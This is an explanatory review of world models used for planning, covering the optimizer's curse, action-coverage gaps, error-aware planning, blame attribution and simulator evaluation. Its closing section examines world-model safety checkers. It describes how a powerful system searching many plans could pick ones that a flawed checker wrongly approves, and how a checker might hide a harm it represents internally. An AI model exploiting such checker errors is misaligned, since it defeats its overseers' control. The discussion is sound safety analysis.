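Suppose a robot has to push a box as close as possible to a mark. It considers 1,000 pushes, each of which would actually leave the box 10 centimetres away. The model's predicted distances have random errors of typically 2 centimetres, as often too high as too low, so nearly 99 percent of them are within 5 centimetres of the truth. The planner picks the push with the smallest predicted distance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that prediction will be about 3.5 centimetres, which is 6.5 centimetres too low. With only ten pushes, it would be about 3 centimetres too low. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.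 The effect is weaker when the pushes actually differ a lot in quality, because the push with the best prediction is then more likely to be a good one.

A planner that can choose any action has more ways to leave the familiar range. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) tested several world models on six tasks with available demonstrations. When the planner searched over all possible actions, every model succeeded in only 3 to 8 percent of attempts. The planner then searched only over the random inputs to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on the demonstrations, so every candidate was something the policy might do. With this restriction, planning with two of the models did better than their policies alone. The paper concludes that the unrestricted planner was exploiting the models' errors. The results support this, since the same two models helped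 when the search stayed close to familiar behaviour. However, the restriction also prevents the planner from discovering a good action that the policy would never produce.

### Actions missing from the data

A world model usually learns from records of what people or robots chose to do, so its training data contains few examples of actions they avoid. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Records of human driving, for example, include many drivers slowing down behind a lorry and almost none accelerating into it. A model trained on them can only extrapolate when it predicts the result of accelerating, even if the road, the lorry and the weather all resemble the training data.

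Ordinary actions can also lead to bad predictions if people in the training data took them only for particular reasons. Drivers mostly brake hard when something is in the way, so a model may learn to predict an obstacle whenever the car brakes hard. That prediction would be good when a person is driving but bad when a computer brakes at random.

A small change in behaviour can quickly lead to unfamiliar situations. If a new controller departs from the recorded behaviour on 5 percent of steps, about 40 percent of its ten-step runs will include at least one departure, and the steps after a departure may be unfamiliar too. A test on held-out recordings won't reveal this, because they have the same gaps as the training data.

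### Using the model only where it is reliable

One early response was *selective planning*, in which an agent estimates its model's accuracy for each input and uses the model only where the estimated accuracy is high. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) shows that selective planning depends heavily on the quality of that estimate.

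In one test problem, an agent walks ten steps down a hallway and can win a prize if it arrives when a status light is at full intensity. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires remembering its previous value, and the model uses only the current one. Two other lights turn on together when the agent has won. The model averages over the cases it can't distinguish and predicts that each of these two lights will be at one-third intensity, which the agent treats as off, so it never predicts a win. An agent that planned five steps ahead with this model never learned to walk to the prize, while an agent with no model did.

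The researchers then made the agent rely less on the model when its predictions were uncertain. When they measured uncertainty about the next observation, the agent did no better than without a model, because the status light was always hard to predict and the agent distrusted predictions even where the light didn't matter. Measuring how much the predicted rewards varied worked better, until the researchers increased the number of prize lights from two to ten. With ten lights, a version of the model that gave each light a one-in-three chance of turning on put the probability of a win at 1 in 59,049. Such a rare outcome hardly affects the measured variation, so the model looked reliable and the agent did worse than with no model.

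Bounding-box inference instead calculates the lowest and highest values each quantity could take and carries these ranges forward through the plan. A wide range in the final reward is a warning, even if the model gives the extremes a low probability. Talvitie and colleagues found that this supported selective planning reliably. But the ranges can include combinations of values that never occur, so the method may reject some usable predictions.

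### Whose fault was it?

When an agent with a learned model fails, its developers need to know whether to improve the planner or the model. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026, under review) proves that a record of failures may not be enough to tell which.

A robot pushing a box can illustrate the situation used in the proof. A gentle push always fails and a hard push always works, but the planner considers only gentle and medium pushes. The model predicts that every push will fail, so the planner rates gentle and medium pushes equally and defaults to a gentle one. If a medium push would have worked, the model is at fault, because an accurate model would have led the planner to choose it. If a medium push would also have failed, the planner is at fault for not considering a hard one. The robot pushes gently and fails in both cases, so the records are identical however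 long they get.

The model's prediction was correct for every push the robot made. If a medium push works some of the time, the planner and the model each cause part of the loss, and any estimate of the model's share based only on the records could be off by half of the total loss or more. To get a better estimate, the robot has to try medium pushes. In 400 pairs of simulated cases like this one, Zhu and colleagues could identify the cause only about half the time from the records alone, but every time after enough targeted trials.

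The paper also shows that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse a choice between nearly equal actions. Suppose a gentle push works 50 percent of the time and a medium push 49.5 percent, but the model predicts 50.5 percent for the medium push. This error of one percentage point makes the planner choose the medium push, which is slightly less likely to work.

That single reversal lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point, but errors can add up over a long plan. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most one percentage point, then by the paper's formula the predicted total can be off by up to 0.45 points over ten steps and 49.5 points over a hundred.

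### Accepting an action only when the margin is large enough

Zhu and colleagues therefore judge the model separately for each decision. The agent has a usual action and a candidate to replace it, and accepts the candidate only if

predicted gain − bound on model error − estimation error > 0.

The predicted gain is how much better the candidate does in the model's simulations. The bound on model error is the most the model could be wrong about that gain. Estimation error arises because the agent runs only a limited number of simulations.

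For example, suppose the candidate raises the predicted chance of success by 0.12, the model-error bound is 0.08 and the estimation error is 0.02. The margin is 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the agent accepts the candidate. If the bound were 0.11, the margin would be −0.01 and the agent would keep its usual action. The candidate could still be good, but the agent would need more evidence from real trials. More simulations can reduce the estimation error but can't correct the model. The number of real trials needed scales with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many.

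Conformal calibration can set the model-error bound, using earlier proposals whose real gains are known. The resulting guarantee limits the share of all proposals that are accepted but bring no gain. It doesn't directly limit the share of accepted proposals that bring no gain. Suppose the guarantee is 5 percent and the agent accepts 200 of 1,000 proposals. Up to 50 of those 200, or a quarter, may bring no gain. If the agent accepted only 50 of the 1,000, the guarantee would allow all 50 to bring no gain.

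A new planner or a retrained model also needs a new calibration. In a small world with a finite number of states, a tester can avoid both problems by trying every action in every state often enough to bound all the model's errors at once. The bound holds whatever the planner proposes later. In one experiment, 664 real trials were enough for 200 later decisions, with less than a 5 percent chance of accepting even one that was not an improvement. Testing each decision separately would have taken 350,400 trials. This method is impossible in a setting like a busy street, which has too many states to test.

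In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every candidate with a positive predicted gain led to harmful choices in 5.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent under the rule. Zhu and colleagues also adapted the rule for language models that call software tools. A separate world model proposed revisions to the agent's tool calls, and each method accepted or rejected them. The table gives success rates for one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, on three benchmarks.

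| Method | BFCL | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| Accept every revision | 23% | 67% | 63% |
| Consistency-based rule | 46% | 97% | 97% |
| Dual-Frontier | 78% | 99% | 98% |

Accepting every revision did very badly on BFCL, which is strong evidence that an agent shouldn't follow its world model unconditionally. The evidence for this particular rule is more mixed. On API-Bank and NexusRaven, the consistency-based rule did almost as well as this one. API-Bank was also an unusually favourable test, because the agent and the revisions must almost never have failed on the same request. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 12 percent of requests, and no method of choosing between them could have reached 99 percent. The guarantee for the small finite worlds also doesn't cover the versions of the rule used on these benchmarks.

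### When validation error improves and control collapses

Developers usually train a world model for many passes through the data and keep a version with low error on held-out recordings. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) found that a version chosen this way can be useless for control.

A world model learned from 872 human attempts at LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land softly on a pad. At each step, a planner tried 384 sequences of 25 actions in the model, refined the search over four rounds, and took the first action of the best sequence. Each training run produced 100 saved versions of the model, and the planner played 20 games with each version.

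In one run, the agent's average score, smoothed over neighbouring versions, rose to 153 after 310 passes through the data (a perfect landing scores over 200). After 380 passes it collapsed, while the error on held-out recordings kept falling. Five of eight runs with identical code and data collapsed. Another run reached 99 but ended at −32 on one graphics card, while the same setup ended at 158 on a different card. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst validation error late in training had by far the best final score.

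In earlier versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that a measure calculated from the model and recorded data could predict the collapse. They withdrew the claim after testing it on more runs. They also screened 108 summaries of such measures, and none predicted the collapse better than chance could explain. The most promising had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the first set of runs, but close to zero in 12 new ones.

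The study doesn't confirm that the planner caused the collapses by exploiting the model's errors. The planner's imagined observations stayed about equally close to the training data in healthy and collapsing runs, and its predicted advantage over the human pilots was also similar. Most tests of the planner didn't cover the landing, though, so they may have missed the cause. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but when the model predicted a crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a penalty of only 7 to 10. This serious weakness appeared in every run tested, so it can't explain why only some collapsed.

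A policy trained entirely inside one version of the same kind of model scored about as well as one trained in the actual game, with roughly 65 times less game data. But the researchers had found the good versions by running the planner in the game. The problem doesn't occur in every task, since none of eight runs collapsed when the task was moving a simulated arm to a target. Because the recorded data didn't reveal the problem on LunarLander, a developer should reserve some real trials for choosing between versions of a model.

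### When the model is the examiner

A learned model can also serve as a simulator for testing another system, such as a self-driving car's software. The software chooses actions, the simulator generates what happens next, and the developer checks whether the car crashed. Oefinger and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual situation, where engineers use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted driver. In July 2026 they proposed a five-level ladder of evidence. A simulator must pass each level before moving to the next.

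| Level | What passing it establishes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The simulated world looks plausible | Scores for visual quality and smoothness over time |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different scenes | Scenes that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and a stated time span | A declared training range, a limit on drift, and detection and refusal of inputs outside |
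| L3, failure-attributable | Developers can trace a failure to the simulator or the driving software | Known signs of failure on unfamiliar inputs, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The tests of the lower levels used two driving models, Vista and Epona, with 400 short clips for each. An existing program estimated the manoeuvre and path in each generated video, and these estimates were compared with the command.

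| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video-quality score (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Quality score more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 52 | 86 |
| Clips showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Longest time span with an average distance within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better-looking video than Epona but followed commands less well, so a developer who chose by visual quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing a driver. Both did better than the 12.5 percent expected by chance, so both passed L1.

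The test covered only two models, so it shows that visual quality and action-following can diverge, but not how often they do. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated the Epona videos themselves. Neither model passed L2. The time spans in the table measure how long a video follows the command, not how long it matches what a real car would do. The researchers didn't test whether either model can refuse unfamiliar inputs.

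The higher levels are harder to reach. For L3, Oefinger and colleagues suggest using records of real failures, such as times when a human driver had to take over. The difficulty with blame in *Dual-Frontier* could also arise here, although that result concerns a planner that uses the model rather than a simulator that tests a driver. Developers may need to repeat some of the simulated manoeuvres on a test track. An L4 correlation can also weaken once developers start using it. If they train driving software to score well in the simulator, they may select software that benefits from the simulator's errors. The software used to measure the correlation was much less likely to benefit from them.

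### Can a bounded model keep a powerful system safe?

Some AI safety researchers want to use a world model to check a powerful system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. The model would predict whether an action breaks a stated safety rule, and the system could take the action only if it passed the check.

Supporters argue that such a model needs to predict only the quantities in the safety rule, and only for the actions the system can propose. Engineers, for example, can already show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without predicting when one will occur. Likewise, a detailed model of the human body might be enough to check whether a new drug is toxic, even if it covers far fewer subjects than the AI that designed the drug. The model can also be uncertain about some details, just as we can predict that a dropped glass will break without predicting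 exactly where each piece will land.

Critics reply that almost anything can affect the quantities in a safety rule. To predict whether a business plan will eventually hurt someone, a model may have to predict how customers, competitors and governments will react, which is nearly as hard as predicting the world in general. Ordinary engineering checks may already be enough for the cases a narrow model can handle. In harder cases, the checking model may have to be about as capable as the system it checks, and people would then have to trust a second system they don't understand. Such a model might also represent a harm internally but output only what a human would conclude, like the human imitator in the museum example.

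The optimizer's curse makes the critics' case stronger. Unlike an earthquake, which doesn't search for the weak point in an engineer's calculations, a powerful system searches through many plans. Suppose the check wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the plans that break the rule. If the system considers a million such plans, about 100 of them will pass. If some of those serve its goal better than the safe plans do, the system can choose one without intending any harm. That choice can lead to situations that nobody has tested, where people can no longer tell whether the model's predictions are right.

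Supporters can answer by limiting what the system may propose. A drug-design system could submit only molecules similar to those used to test the toxicity model, and the check could reject all others, much as regulators normally disregard predictions outside a model's applicability domain. This is a good answer for narrow tasks with a limited set of outputs. For a system that runs a company or does open-ended research, nobody has shown how to set such a limit without ruling out most of the useful work. Even in drug design, the limit would exclude the most novel molecules, which may be the ones people wanted the system to find.
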